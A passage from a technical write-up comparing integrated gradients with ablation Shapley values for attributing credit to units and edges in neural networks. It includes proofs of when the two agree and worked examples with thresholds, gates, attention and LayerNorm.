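| Activations by stage | about 125, 125 | 7/3 | 3 | 5/3 | 7 |
| All masks at once | 7, 6 | 5/3 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 4 |

Only the last row's values sum to the actual change of 4, so the first row can't be used to divide that change among all edges. The first row is the right standard for predicting the effect of patching a single edge, and the last row is far from it for $H \to \text{output}$.

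On a graph this small, one can also calculate the discrete Shapley value directly, because three players have only eight combinations. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses a game of this size inside each attention head. The players are the head's query, key and value inputs, each carrying either clean or corrupted information. Their Shapley values determine how much weight each input receives in the head's edge scores.

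For the three edges in the example, the ablation Shapley values are $\tfrac76$, $\tfrac76$ and $\tfrac53$, while the exact path integral gives $\tfrac53$, $\tfrac56$ and $\tfrac32$. Both sets sum to 4 but rank the edges differently. Because $H$ squares its input, the mask on $x \to H$ enters the metric as $a^2$, so that edge gets twice the credit of $H \to \text{output}$ on the diagonal. The on–off game gives the two edges equal credit, since $a^2 = a$ when $a$ is 0 or 1.

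## Proofs of when path integrals equal ablation Shapley values

In the three-edge graph, the metric was $M = (c + a^2 b)^2$. Suppose we expand the square and replace every power of a mask with its first power. The result is $c + ab + 2abc$, which equals $M$ in all eight on–off combinations. Its integrated gradients from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$ are

$$\int_0^1 (t + 2t^2)\,dt = \tfrac76 \ \text{ for } a \text{ and for } b, \qquad \int_0^1 (1 + 2t^2)\,dt = \tfrac53 \ \text{ for } c .$$

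These values equal the ablation Shapley values of the original graph. The same substitution works for every ablation game and gives a precise condition for the two methods to agree.

### Owen's multilinear extension

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended a game from the corners of a cube to its interior. His extension is linear in each variable and equals the game's value at every corner:

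$$f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl[\prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)\Bigr]\, v(S) .$$

Suppose we keep each unit $j$ at its actual activation with probability $p_j$ and ablate it otherwise, independently of the other units. The bracket is then the probability that we keep exactly the units in $S$, so $f$ is the average output under random ablation.

Because $f$ is linear in $p_i$, its slope in that variable is the difference between its values at $p_i = 1$ and $p_i = 0$. This is the average effect of switching unit $i$ on. If every other unit is on with probability $t$, the slope is

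$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the number of units in $S$. Integrating by parts repeatedly gives

$$\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!},$$

which is the weight in Shapley's formula for a set of size $s$. Therefore

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt .$$

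The ablation Shapley value is itself a gradient integral along a diagonal. This follows from the random arrival times used earlier, because if unit $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other unit is already present with probability $t$.

The one-at-a-time scores are the slopes at the two ends of this integral. At $t = 0$ the slope is the gain from restoring unit $i$ alone, and at $t = 1$ it is the loss from removing unit $i$ alone. The slope at $t = \tfrac12$ is the Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other units equal weight. Banzhaf values need not sum to the total change in output. For the product of three units with activations of 1, each unit gets $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, for a total of $\tfrac34$ rather than 1.

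Computing the exact Shapley value with Owen's formula still takes a lot of computation, because the slope at each $t$ is a sum over exponentially many sets. But the formula also gives a way to estimate the value, by choosing several values of $t$ and drawing random sets at each. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sample this way but favour very small and very large sets, so they estimate an average of a variable's effects with different weights from the Shapley value's. They judged rankings of input variables by deleting the top-ranked variables and retraining the model. The exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it, so a poor estimate of the Shapley value may still be useful for choosing which variables to delete.

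### Random ablation and scaled activations

Integrated gradients follows the same diagonal but integrates the slopes of a different function. Let $Z_j$ be 1 if unit $j$ stays on and 0 if we ablate it, each with probability $t$ of being 1, and write $\Delta h_j = h_j - h'_j$ as before. At a fraction $t$ of the way along, the two methods use

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[G(h'_1 + Z_1 \Delta h_1, \dots, h'_n + Z_n \Delta h_n)\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad G(h'_1 + t\,\Delta h_1, \dots, h'_n + t\,\Delta h_n).$$

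On the left, we run the network on many random ablations and average the outputs. On the right, we run it once with every unit scaled to a fraction $t$ of its change. The scaled state is the average of the random states, so the two sides differ only in whether we average before or after running the rest of the network.

The order matters a good deal for $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ with activations of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. At $t = \tfrac14$, the scaled activations sum to 1 and the output reaches its cap. Under random ablation at the same $t$, both units are off with probability $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34$, so the average output is 0.4375. The scaled path gives the split of $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ found earlier. Random ablation gives each unit a credit of $\tfrac12$, because each unit's slope is $1 - t$, the probability that the other unit is off, and this integrates to $\tfrac12$.

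### The agreement theorem

Sun and Sundararajan determined exactly when the order of averaging makes no difference. For a sufficiently smooth function $F$, integrated gradients and the ablation Shapley value agree for every choice of baseline and actual values if and only if

$$F = \text{a multilinear function} + g_1(h_1) + \dots + g_n(h_n),$$

where each $g_i$ is any function of one variable.

To prove the "if" direction, we can treat the parts of $F$ separately, because both methods are linear in $F$. For $g_i(h_i)$, both give unit $i$ the whole change $g_i(h_i) - g_i(h'_i)$ and the other units nothing. For the multilinear part, let $p_j$ be the fraction of the distance from $h'_j$ to $h_j$ that unit $j$ has moved. The output is then linear in each $p_j$. Such a function is determined by its values at the corners of the box, so the output equals Owen's extension everywhere, and the two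 methods compute the same integral.

Under random ablation, the average of $Z_1 Z_2$ is $t \cdot t$, the product of the scaled values, because the two units are independent. The average of $Z_1^2$ is $t$ rather than $t^2$, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it. Squares and higher powers make the two methods differ when they multiply another unit.

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) proves the same direction from Shapley's four conditions, using each condition once. For a product of $k$ variables that all go from 0 to 1, the conditions require each variable to get an equal share. Integrated gradients gives each variable $\int_0^1 t^{k-1}\,dt = 1/k$, and linearity extends the result to sums of products. The paper notes that this result is not in Owen's article, but Sun and Sundararajan had published it in 2011.

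The simplest case is a linear function. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features of a language model for their effect on a small classifier, and shows that gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are identical when the classifier is linear. It rightly treats this agreement as a check on the code, not as evidence that the methods support each other. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also agree when the function is multilinear. The firm's spending in the earlier example is multilinear because it is a product of three variables, so its integrated-gradients credits of 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 are also its Shapley values.

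The theorem also covers a neuron whose output is the square of a weighted sum. If two units contribute $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the sum, then

$$(c_1 + c_2)^2 = c_1^2 + c_2^2 + 2c_1c_2,$$

which is two one-variable functions plus a multilinear term. Measured from zero, both methods give unit 1 a credit of $c_1^2 + c_1c_2$. The agreement ends with the cube. If the contributions are 1 and 2, the output is 27, and integrated gradients divides it into 9 and 18, while the Shapley values are 10 and 17.

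Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, proved agreement for a narrower class, sums of one-variable functions and products of two variables. Their proof pairs each order of switching units on with its reverse and shows that the deviations from the straight path cancel. So if units interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give every Shapley value exactly, with about $2n$ runs of the network. This fails for a product of three units, because the middle unit gets no credit in either order.

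### The gap as a difference between two triangles

The "only if" direction comes from a formula for how much the path integral differs from the Shapley value when there are two units. In a plot with $h_1$ on the horizontal axis and $h_2$ on the vertical axis, the baseline is the lower left corner of a rectangle and the actual state is the upper right corner. The straight path between them cuts the rectangle into two triangles. The formula uses the integral over each triangle of the interaction $\partial_{12}F$, the rate at which the slope of $F$ in one unit changes as the other unit changes.

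Start with the triangle above the diagonal. For each value of $h_2$, integrating $\partial_{12}F$ across the triangle gives the slope in $h_2$ on the diagonal minus the slope on the left edge, where $h_1$ is at baseline. Integrating over $h_2$ then gives

$$\iint_{\text{above}} \partial_{12}F = \mathrm{IG}_2 - \bigl[F(h'_1, h_2) - F(h'_1, h'_2)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the effect of switching on unit 2 first. The triangle below the diagonal relates the credit to the effect of switching on unit 2 last:

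$$\iint_{\text{below}} \partial_{12}F = \bigl[F(h_1, h_2) - F(h_1, h'_2)\bigr] - \mathrm{IG}_2 .$$

The Shapley value $\phi_2$ is the average of the two brackets. Subtracting the first equation from the second and halving the result gives

$$\phi_2 - \mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac12\left(\iint_{\text{below}} \partial_{12}F - \iint_{\text{above}} \partial_{12}F\right).$$

The gap for unit 1 is equal and opposite, because both methods divide the same total. Below the diagonal, unit 1 is further along than unit 2. If the interaction is stronger there than above the diagonal, ablation gives unit 2 more credit than the path integral does.

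For $F = h_1^2 h_2$ with both units going from 0 to 1, the interaction is $2h_1$. Its integral is $\tfrac23$ below the diagonal and $\tfrac13$ above it, so the gap is half the difference, $\tfrac16$. This matches the difference between the Shapley value of $h_2$, which is $\tfrac12$, and its integrated gradient, which is $\tfrac13$.

The formula gives a simple bound. Suppose the rectangle has area $A$ and the interaction varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within it. Each triangle has area $A/2$, so the two integrals differ by at most $A\varepsilon/2$, and

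$$|\phi_2 - \mathrm{IG}_2| \le \frac{A\varepsilon}{4}.$$

A strong interaction is therefore harmless if it is constant. In the example, the interaction runs from 0 to 2 and the bound is $\tfrac12$, three times the actual gap. The bound is tight only when the interaction is uniformly high in one triangle and uniformly low in the other. If the interaction instead changes at a constant rate across the rectangle, the gap is exactly

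$$\phi_2 - \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{A}{12}\bigl(\Delta h_1\,\partial_{112}F - \Delta h_2\,\partial_{122}F\bigr).$$

Here $\partial_{112}F$ and $\partial_{122}F$ are the rates at which the interaction changes as $h_1$ and $h_2$ move. Halving both units' changes divides this gap by eight but only about halves the credits. For $h_1^2 h_2$, moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 1.1)$ changes the output by 0.331, and the gap is 0.00017, about 0.05 per cent of that change. Starting from zero, the gap was 17 per cent. For smooth functions, choosing a baseline close to the actual state therefore makes the two methods give nearly equal credits.

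The rest of the proof uses the formula to derive a condition on $F$. If the methods agree for all endpoints, the interaction has equal integrals over the two triangles in every rectangle. If we cut a rectangle into quarters and subtract the equations for the lower left and upper right quarters from the equation for the whole, we find that the interaction has the same integral over the upper left and lower right quarters. Repeating this with small rectangles links any point to any other point below and to the right of it, so the interaction has the same value at both. For any two points, there is a third point below and to the right of both, so the interaction is constant everywhere.

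With more than two units, we can vary two at a time and hold the others fixed. The interaction between units $i$ and $j$ then cannot depend on $h_i$ or $h_j$, but it may depend on the other units. Integrating this condition shows that the function must be a multilinear function plus functions of one variable.

The formula also shows that disagreement comes from states where one unit has moved much further than another. Ward and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer the straight path, since a model may have had no training data in such states. They trained a classifier on 600 points along a diagonal band, then retrained it with extra points scattered over the whole square. The straight-path credits hardly changed. With 200 extra points, the first variable's Shapley value was about six times the second's for some inputs on the band, where the two had been equal before. However, the classifier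 had learned from the extra points how the true probabilities behave away from the band, so the Shapley values reflected a real change in its response to switching one variable. That change matters if someone will switch variables separately, as in an ablation experiment.

### Agreement at one pair of endpoints

The theorem requires the two methods to agree for every baseline and every actual state. A researcher usually has only one of each, and the methods can agree on that pair for other reasons. The most common reason is symmetry, as in $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ with equal activations.

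Integrated gradients and Shapley values can match on many inputs that share a baseline even if the function is not of the required form. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, from a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For $h_1^2 h_2^2$, both methods give each unit half the output, whatever the final activations. But this function is not of the required form, and the methods disagree when going from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, where the Shapley values are $1.5$ and $2.5$ and integrated gradients gives about $1.17$ and $2.83$. Sun and Sundararajan note that their proof depends on comparing attributions between arbitrary pairs of endpoints, which a cost-sharing problem with a fixed starting point of zero does not allow.

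The proof of the "only if" direction also assumes that the interaction exists and is continuous, and that the order of differentiation does not matter. Networks built from $\max(0, z)$ violate these assumptions at their kinks, so they need separate calculations. The "if" direction requires less smoothness. A one-variable part can have a kink because both methods credit its total change to its own unit.

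*The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) extends the diagonal formula to games with kinks and jumps, including majority voting and markets for gloves that are worth something only in complete sets. It shows how to define the path value for such games, but because its players form a continuum, it does not imply that the value matches the effects of ablating whole units.

### Splitting each unit into steps

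A series of intermediate games connects the two methods. Suppose each unit switches on in $m$ equal steps instead of all at once, and each step is a separate player. A unit's credit is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With $m = 1$ this sum is the ablation Shapley value, and as $m$ grows it approaches the Aumann–Shapley value.

For $F = h_1^2 h_2$ at $(1, 1)$ we can find the credit for every $m$. One step of $h_2$ raises the output by $h_1^2/m$, so the $m$ steps together receive the average value of $h_1^2$ at the moment when a step of $h_2$ arrives. At time $t$, each of the $m$ steps of $h_1$ has arrived with probability $t$. The activation $h_1$ therefore has mean $t$ and variance $t(1-t)/m$, and the average of its square is the squared mean plus the variance. The credit of $h_2$ is

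$$\int_0^1 \left(t^2 + \frac{t(1-t)}{m}\right)dt = \frac13 + \frac{1}{6m}.$$

| Steps per unit | Credit to $h_1$ | Credit to $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ablation Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 50 | 0.663 | 0.337 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The term $1/(6m)$ comes entirely from the variance of $h_1$ under random switching. Smaller steps bring $h_1$ closer to its average, so averaging before running the network and averaging afterward give more similar results. For a multilinear function, the variance has no effect and the credits are the same for every $m$.

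In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) prove this convergence for interactions with continuous slopes, with an error inversely proportional to the number of steps. They test the same product and report credits of 0.333 and 0.667 at 50 steps, although the exact values are 0.337 and 0.663.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, start from integrated gradients instead. They describe the straight path as a shortcut that can misjudge individual variables, so they average integrated gradients over baselines in which a random set of variables is already on. For $h_1^2 h_2$, half of their baselines have both units off and half have one unit on, which gives $h_2$ a credit of $\tfrac{5}{12}$. This is halfway between the integrated gradients and Shapley credits, and equals the credit with two steps per unit.

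Belahcen and Mussard call the limit of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ the ground truth and the equal split an "irreducible bias". *Distributing Synergy Functions* also finds a split in proportion to the exponents more equitable. Both judgements assume that intermediate activations matter. If the only interventions are to leave a unit alone or ablate it, $h_1^2 h_2$ and $h_1 h_2$ always give the same output at $(1, 1)$, so the experiment provides no reason to give $h_1$ twice as much credit as $h_2$.

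The difference also depends on how we measure a unit. If we record $u = h_1^2$ as the unit's activation instead of $h_1$, the output becomes $u h_2$, and integrated gradients gives each unit $\tfrac12$. Ward and colleagues point out that Shapley values do not change when we stretch a variable non-linearly, whereas straight-path credits generally do. A researcher using integrated gradients therefore has to choose whether to measure a neuron before or after its nonlinearity, even if each measurement determines the other.

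In Belahcen and Mussard's tests on models with few inputs, the choice of split usually had little effect on rankings. Splitting variables into steps changed the order of importance in 17 of 138 credit applications. It made more difference in one heart-disease prediction, where three variables jointly raised the score by 0.0103. The equal split credited cholesterol with $+0.0034$, while the stepwise split credited it with $-0.0044$. The equal split can never give a variable a negative share of a positive interaction, so it cannot show such a reversal.

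The steps in this argument can also be real units. Suppose a layer has two groups of $m$ neurons, every neuron goes from 0 to 1, and the output is the square of the first group's mean times the second group's mean. Ablating whole neurons is the same game as before, and the second group's Shapley values sum to $\tfrac13 + 1/(6m)$. With 100 neurons in each group, they sum to 0.335, compared with 0.333 for integrated gradients. The two methods can nearly agree in a wide layer even if the function is far from multilinear, as long as the output depends smoothly on a few pooled quantities and no single neuron contributes much to any of them.

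Stiller and colleagues made relevant measurements, though for inputs and not hidden units. In networks that predict how a physical system evolves, they treated the points of the input grid as players and compared integrated gradients with Shapley values estimated from a very large sample. For a model of shallow water, the median correlation was 0.729 with 64 points, 0.915 with 256 and 0.898 with 1,024. For a simple model of one-dimensional flow, it was 0.999 with 64 points and 0.958 with 1,024. The rise from 64 to 256 points in the first model is expected from refining the grid. The declines at larger sizes may reflect noise in the Shapley estimates, because the same number of samples has to cover more players. Changing the grid also changes the network's input, so this is not a clean test of the theorem. Stiller and colleagues attribute the good agreement in most of their models to the games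 being close to additive.

### Edges in a deep linear network

In a deep linear network, every component outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and there are no nonlinearities between layers. The output is a linear function of the input, but it is not a linear function of the edge masks, because the masks along a path multiply one another. If the metric is linear in the final output, then

$$M(\text{masks}) - M(\text{all corrupted}) = \sum_{P} c_P \prod_{e \in P} m_e .$$

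The sum runs over all paths $P$ from the embeddings to the output, and $c_P$ is the change that path $P$ carries when all its edges are clean. Sun and Sundararajan give an example of the same form, in which a retailer's expected sales are a sum over routes through its website and each route contributes the product of its click probabilities.

No path uses an edge twice, so the metric is multilinear in the masks. By the agreement theorem, the Aumann–Shapley value of the edge game equals its ablation Shapley value. Each path divides its change equally among its edges, so the credit of edge $e$ is

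$$A_e = \phi_e = \sum_{P \text{ through } e} \frac{c_P}{|P|},$$

where $|P|$ is the number of edges in the path. For a single path of three edges that carries a change of 1, each edge gets $\tfrac13$.

In a linear network with the same graph as GPT-2 small, the longest path has 25 edges, so each mask's slope along the diagonal is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most 24. Gaussian quadrature with 13 points integrates such a polynomial exactly. The path integral would therefore give the exact Shapley values of all 32,491 edges in 13 forward and backward passes, plus one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, whereas enumerating every combination of edges would require $2^{32{,}491}$ runs.

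Methods that measure credit one layer or one edge at a time give different numbers even in this simple network. Patching any single edge of the three-edge path removes the whole change, so each edge scores 1. Since the network is linear, the gradient at an edge's destination is the same on every prompt, so EAP, EAP-IG and stage-by-stage interpolation also give each edge 1, for a total of 3. More integration steps do not bring these scores closer to $\tfrac13$, because the integrals are already exact. They divide the change among the edges of one layer at a time instead of among all the edges in the graph.

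The choice of players can also reverse a ranking. In the small graph with edges $x \to H$, $H \to \text{output}$ and $x \to \text{output}$, suppose the path through $H$ carries a change of 1.5 and the direct edge carries a change of 1.

| Edge | All edges as players | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| $x \to H$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| $H \to \text{output}$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| $x \to \text{output}$ | 1 | 1 |
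| Sum | 2.5 | 4 |

The direct edge ranks first when all edges are players, but last when credit is computed one layer at a time. The layer-by-layer ranking also correctly predicts which single patch does the most damage.

*Shapley Flow* (2020) makes the layer-by-layer convention an explicit rule for graphs of variables. For each boundary between the inputs and the output, the credits of the edges that cross it must add up to the full change in the output. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, an edge that crosses two boundaries must get the same credit at both. To satisfy this, Shapley Flow updates edges by following each route to the output before starting another, then averages over all such orders. A three-edge path has only one such order, and each of its edges gets the full amount.

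The boundary rule has an advantage when we redraw the graph. Suppose we add a component that copies its input to the output unchanged, placing it on the three-edge path. The network computes the same output, but the path now has four edges, so the edge game lowers each edge's credit from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac14$. Under the boundary rule each edge still gets 1. The credit of an edge on a long path in the edge game therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher has divided the network into components.

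## Exact calculations of where the two credits diverge

Deep linear networks satisfy the condition of the agreement theorem, but networks used in practice also contain thresholds, maxima, gates and normalization, which usually violate it. Two hidden units are enough to show how each operation affects the two credits. In these calculations, the path credit is activation-space IG, the Shapley credit is the ablation Shapley value, and the baseline is zero unless stated otherwise.

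### Thresholds

Suppose a neuron in the next layer responds once a weighted sum of two units exceeds 1:

$$F = \max(0,\; 2h_1 + h_2 - 1),$$

with both activations at 1, so that the output rises from 0 to 2. On the straight path, the weighted sum reaches the threshold a third of the way along. The slopes are 2 and 1 for the remaining two thirds, which gives path credits of $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac23$. In the ablation game, $h_1$ alone produces 1, $h_2$ alone produces 0, and together they produce 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley credits of $\tfrac32$ and $\tfrac12$.

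The proportional rule for weighted sums gives path credits in the ratio 2 to 1 wherever the threshold lies. The Shapley credits depend on which units can cross the threshold alone.

| Threshold | Output | Path: $h_1$, $h_2$ | Shapley: $h_1$, $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

With a threshold of 0, no combination of the units' activations falls below it, so the neuron is linear over the whole box and the methods must agree. With a threshold of 2, neither unit can produce any output without the other, so ablation splits the credit equally. The methods agree at 1.5 only by coincidence, because of these particular activations.

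The two-triangle formula explains all four rows, even though the neuron has a kink. The slopes change only on the line where the weighted sum equals the threshold, so the whole interaction lies on that line. For these weights, the integral over each triangle equals the length of the $h_2$ range that the line covers inside it. When the threshold is 1, the line covers $h_2$ from 0 to $\tfrac13$ below the diagonal and from $\tfrac13$ to 1 above it. The gap for $h_2$ is half of $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23$, or $-\tfrac16$. When the threshold is 1.5, the diagonal cuts the line in half, so the gap is zero.

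A whole network has many kinks, and their gaps can partly cancel. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained networks of $\max(0, z)$ neurons on 10,000 noisy samples from known functions. One function was a sum of five one-variable terms, for which the two methods agree exactly. The methods differed on the trained network at the 100 points tested, but the researchers judged the differences not substantial. For a second function, with interactions that included a maximum and an absolute value, the differences in the trained network were not much larger than those in the function itself. These results suggest that kinks need not cause large gaps if the network has learned a fairly smooth function, but they cover credits for at most eight inputs, so they provide little evidence about a layer of hidden units.

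### A backup unit

A maximum can be built from a single threshold, since $\max(h_1, h_2) = h_2 + \max(0, h_1 - h_2)$, but the two credits disagree much more here. Let the activations be 1 and 0.9. Along the straight path, $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$, so the output equals $h_1$ and the path credits are 1 and 0. In the ablation game, $h_2$ adds 0.9 when switched on first and nothing when switched on second, so it gets the average, 0.45, and $h_1$ gets 0.55.

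The path credit is also unstable. If $h_2$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the path credits of $h_1$ and $h_2$ change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.1, while their Shapley credits change only from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.5 and 0.6. Changing the baseline can have a similar effect. If $h_2$ starts at 0.5 instead of 0 and still ends at 0.9, it is larger than $h_1$ for the first five sixths of the path. Its path credit is then $\tfrac13$, and that of $h_1$ is $\tfrac16$. The Shapley credits are 0.2 for $h_2$ and 0.3 for $h_1$, so the two methods rank the units in opposite orders.

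Liu and colleagues' objection to using the straight path as a shortcut is strongest here. The path never includes a state in which the backup is on and the main unit is off, so path credit can't distinguish a backup from a useless unit. In the earlier example with activations of 1, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, where the third unit had no effect on the output, the second and third units both get path credit of 0.

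For a minimum, the path credit goes to the smaller variable instead. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend this for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(5, 1)$ because $x_2$ is the critical variable. With their baseline of zero, the Shapley credits are $\tfrac12$ each, as in the earlier example of a minimum, not the 2.5 and $-1.5$ that they report and interpret as $x_1$ pushing the minimum up and $x_2$ pushing it down. Their defence of the path credit still holds, because a small increase in $x_2$ would raise the output and a small increase in $x_1$ would not.

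### Gates and attention

Many components multiply a value by a gate that another unit controls. Let the output be $h_2$ times a sharp switch that opens when $h_1$ passes $\theta$, with both activations at 1. On the straight path, both activations rise together from 0 to 1, and the output stays at 0 until they reach $\theta$. The switch then opens and the output jumps to $\theta$, which gives $h_1$ a path credit of $\theta$. The output then rises with $h_2$ to 1, which gives $h_2$ a path credit of $1 - \theta$. The Shapley credits are $\tfrac12$ each, because neither unit produces any output alone.

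If the switch opens at 0.1, the path credit is one tenth for the gate and nine tenths for the value. Every ablation has the same result wherever the switch opens, as long as it is closed at 0 and open at 1.

The same reasoning works for any gate. Write the output as $v\,g(s)$, where $v$ is the value and $s$ controls the gate. Since the output is linear in $v$, the two credits for the value are

$$\mathrm{IG}_v = \Delta v \int_0^1 g(s(t))\,dt, \qquad \phi_v = \Delta v \cdot \tfrac12\bigl[g(s') + g(s)\bigr],$$

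where $s'$ is the baseline score and $s(t)$ is the score at a fraction $t$ of the way along. The path credit uses the gate's average opening along the path, while the Shapley credit uses the average of its openings at the two ends. The methods agree when those averages do.

Attention is a soft gate of this kind. If a head divides its attention between two earlier words, the weight on the first is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the first word's score minus the second's. Let $v$ be a number that rises from 0 to 1 and that the head copies from the first word.

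| Score moves | Path: $s$, $v$ | Shapley: $s$, $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| from −2 to 6 | 0.26, 0.73 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| from −6 to 6 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| from −6 to 2 | 0.62, 0.27 | 0.44, 0.44 |

In the first row, the score reaches zero a quarter of the way along the path, so the head gives the first word most of its attention for most of the path. The path credits are close to $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, the values a sharp switch at that point would give. In the last row, the gate opens late and the score gets most of the credit. The two methods agree when the score starts and ends at equal distances on either side of zero.

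Treating the attention weight as the unit, instead of the score, removes this gap. The output is then a product of two units, and the path credits for the first row become 0.44 and 0.56, the same as the Shapley credits. The ablation game doesn't change, because ablating the weight has the same effect here as ablating the score. With more than two words, the weights must sum to 1, so it is better to treat each word's weight and value as separate units and ablate all the weights together.

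Some methods avoid the choice by fixing the gate. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) treats attention weights as constants when computing gradients, as RelP does. This gives the value all the credit and the score none, so it doesn't help explain why the head attended to one word and not another. For layers that multiply two branches together, *LibraGrad* instead halves the gradient in each branch. For a plain product measured from zero, this gives each branch half the output, which is also its Shapley credit.

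### Normalization

The largest disagreements come from normalization, which transformers apply before nearly every component. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ added to the variance to prevent division by zero. A simplified version with two units and no subtraction is

$$F = \frac{h_1}{\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \varepsilon}} .$$

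With both activations at 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the output is 0.71. The second unit, $h_2$, appears only in the denominator, so raising it lowers the output. Switching on $h_1$ first gives an output of 1.00, and then switching on $h_2$ lowers it to 0.71. Switching on $h_2$ first has no effect. The Shapley credits are therefore 0.85 for $h_1$ and $-0.15$ for $h_2$.

The path credits are 2.76 and $-2.05$. On the straight path both activations equal $t$, and the credit for the second unit is

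$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = -\int_0^1 \frac{t^2}{(2t^2 + \varepsilon)^{3/2}}\,dt \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(\ln\frac{2\sqrt2}{\sqrt\varepsilon} - 1\right).$$

The logarithm grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Every hundredfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ adds 0.81 to the first credit and subtracts 0.81 from the second. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ these credits are 5.61 and $-4.90$, although the output and the Shapley credits have hardly changed.

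This happens because normalization removes overall scale. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) calls LayerNorm a natural candidate for learning scale invariance, and a path from zero changes only the scale. The output reaches 0.69 within the first 1 per cent of the path. Over the remaining 99 per cent it rises by just 0.02, while the first unit's credit rises by 1.63 and the second's falls by 1.62. The output has a large slope with respect to each unit because changing one activation alone would change the direction of the vector. The path changes both activations together, so their effects almost cancel in the output but accumulate in the separate credits.

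Widening the layer doesn't solve the problem. The running total in GPT-2 small is 768 units wide. If every unit has activation 1 and the output is $h_1$ divided by the root mean square of all 768 activations, the path credit is 6.44 for $h_1$ and $-5.44$ for the other 767 units combined. The corresponding Shapley credits are 1.95 and $-0.95$.

Numerical integration adds a further error. The table uses the two-unit example and takes the slopes at the end of each step.

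| Steps | Credit to $h_1$ | Credit to $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | −1.04 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 1.59 | −1.58 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.60 | −2.05 | 0.55 |
| Exact | 2.76 | −2.05 | 0.71 |

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already shown that multiplying a single gradient by the activations never preserves the total through LayerNorm, and that the loss is greatest when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the variance. Mehri and colleagues proved that using a path from zero does not fix this, because for any fixed number of steps the sum of the credits tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step worked well for smooth functions but gives worse results here. The slope in $h_1$ at the baseline is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon \approx 316$, so with ten steps it would add about 15.8 to that unit's credit.

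Mehri and colleagues deleted patches from an image transformer's input in order of credit and measured how quickly its accuracy fell. Averaged over four datasets, integrated gradients scored 36.6 and a single gradient times the input scored 37.0, where higher is better and a random order scored 26.9. Taking 50 steps along the path therefore brought no improvement over one gradient. We would expect this if normalization spoils the path from zero, but attention and other nonlinear parts could also be responsible.

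They treat the denominator as a constant because they consider the negative credit it receives counterproductive. In the two-unit example, this gives $h_1$ a credit of 0.71 and $h_2$ a credit of zero. These credits are stable and sum to the output, but removing $h_2$ raises the output from 0.71 to 1.00, so its small negative Shapley credit reflects a real effect. The path credit of $-2.05$ has the correct sign but is too large in magnitude.

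### Baselines that keep the norm away from zero

The credits grow without limit only if the path passes through, or very near, a state where the denominator vanishes. For the simplified function that state is the origin. For LayerNorm it is any state in which all the activations are equal, since the variance is then zero. A baseline taken from another prompt will normally avoid both. Suppose the baseline is $(0, 2)$ and the actual state is still $(1, 1)$. The path credits are then 0.52 and 0.19, against Shapley credits of 0.58 and 0.13, and $\varepsilon$ has almost no influence on either. (The second unit's credit is now positive because its activation falls.)

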